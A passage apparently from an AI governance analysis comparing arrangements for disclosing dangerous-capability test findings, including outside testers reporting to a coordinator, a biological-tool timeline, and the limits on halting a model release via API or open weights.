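Only the compulsory regime requires a developer to disclose a finding, and even that depends on the developer having run the test. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore also let outside testers report directly to the coordinator. In their biological example, a wider group of developers could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, so a developer that waits three months to tell anyone uses up a quarter to half of the time defenders have to prepare.

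None of the three arrangements stops the release by itself. A regulator would need separate power to do that, and competition law makes it risky for coalition members to agree on a delay. If the developer sells access through its own servers, it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model after June. If it publishes the weights, a warning could keep the model out of circulation only if it came by 1 June.
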